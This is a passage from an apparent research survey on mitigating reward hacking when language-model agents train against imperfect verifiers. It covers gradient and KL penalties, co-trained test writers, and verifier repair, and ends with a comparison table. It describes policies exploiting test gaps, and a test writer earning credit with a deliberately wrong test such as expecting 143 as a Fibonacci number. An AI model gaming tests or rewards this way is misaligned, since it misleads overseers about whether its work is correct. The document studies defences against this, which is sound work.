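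The gradient penalty adds no information about correctness, so it is still limited by what a verifier's verdicts can reveal. It also relies on the assumption that similar answers deserve similar true rewards, which is doubtful in mathematics, where one digit can make an answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could favour errors if a verifier accepts a broad range of wrong answers, although they didn't observe this. In a simulated bandit, Moya and colleagues found that accepted errors became more common under gradient regularisation.

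*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes reducing the reward when value estimates differ or human annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer hacking incidents in gridworlds and simulated robots. Disagreement is a poor way to detect a unit test's errors, because the test accepts the same wrong program every time.

### Updating the verifier as the agent learns

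If a verifier never changes, the policy has all of training to find its gaps. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a verifier's measured accuracy no longer holds once a policy trains against it. The survey recommends also scoring each attempt with a panel of verifiers that the policy has never encountered, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with rubrics.

Some researchers train the verifier along with the policy. *RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which one language model learns to write tests that expose bugs in another model's programs, while the other learns to write programs that pass. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. This does not yet show that the programs are better, because the model writing them may still find gaps in the tests.

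The test writer can also exploit its own reward. If it writes a test that expects the twelfth Fibonacci number to be 143 instead of 144, a correct program fails and the test writer earns credit for exposing a bug. The programmer then has a reason to produce the wrong number. *ATGen* (2025) guards against this by running a reference program on each test input and rewarding the test writer both for stating the right output and for making a faulty program fail. This requires a correct program for every training task. Another system, CURE, trains both models without reference programs, so if the models misread a task in the same way, the tests and the program can agree on a wrong answer.

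Changing the tests can also disrupt learning, because a program that earned full reward before the change may earn nothing after it. If a new test rejects correct programs, every attempt at a task may fail, and GRPO then gets no learning signal from that task.

Rajan's results suggest that this is a serious risk. The reference fix failed 61.9 per cent of the repair tests that a language model wrote, so using those tests as a reward would have penalised correct work. A language model judge classified seven vulnerable tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. When Rajan instead kept only tests that the reference fix passed and the wrong fix failed, this produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

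Repeatedly attacking and repairing a verifier can strengthen it considerably. Rajan cites a project in which one agent attacked the Terminal-Bench checks and another repaired them, which lowered Claude Opus 5's rate of successful attacks from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent. These figures again measure the verifier rather than an agent's true performance. The number puzzles studied by He and colleagues provide some evidence that true performance improves when the policy and judge change together.

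### The remedies compared

Correcting the reward doesn't make an agent explore, as seen in Island Navigation, so the table also includes two adaptive remedies. The figures come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Remedy | Information it adds | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reward and stored lessons (RetroAgent) | The agent's own assessment of its attempts | Premature convergence | WebShop success rose from 66.9 to 82.3%; accepted errors not measured | A written review of every attempt |
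| Training on altered tasks (Singh and colleagues) | Situations where the usual route fails | Brittle policies | Success on altered tasks was 27.6%, against 11.1% with ordinary tasks only | Building and checking the altered tasks |
| Better verifier before training (Arunkumar and colleagues) | How wrong work can pass | Over-optimisation | True score of 0.871 with an exact reward, 0.667 with a flawed one | Expert work; strict checks may reject good answers |
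| Projected audit correction (Moya and colleagues) | Real correctness of some accepted responses | Over-optimisation | 95.2% correct with a quarter audited, 2.2% with GRPO alone | Accurate audits throughout training |
| KL penalty (Ackermann and colleagues) | None about correctness | Over-optimisation | 55.5% solved with a weak judge, 1.9% without a penalty | Can slow or limit learning |
| Gradient penalty (Ackermann and colleagues) | None about correctness; assumes that errors lie on narrow peaks | Over-optimisation | 67.8% solved with the same judge | A second gradient calculation per update |
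| Updating tests as new errors appear (Rajan) | New tests, checked against a reference solution | Over-optimisation, including errors that appear during training | Successful attacks fell from 69.9 to 12.1%; effect on trained agents not measured | Reference solutions; a reward that keeps changing |
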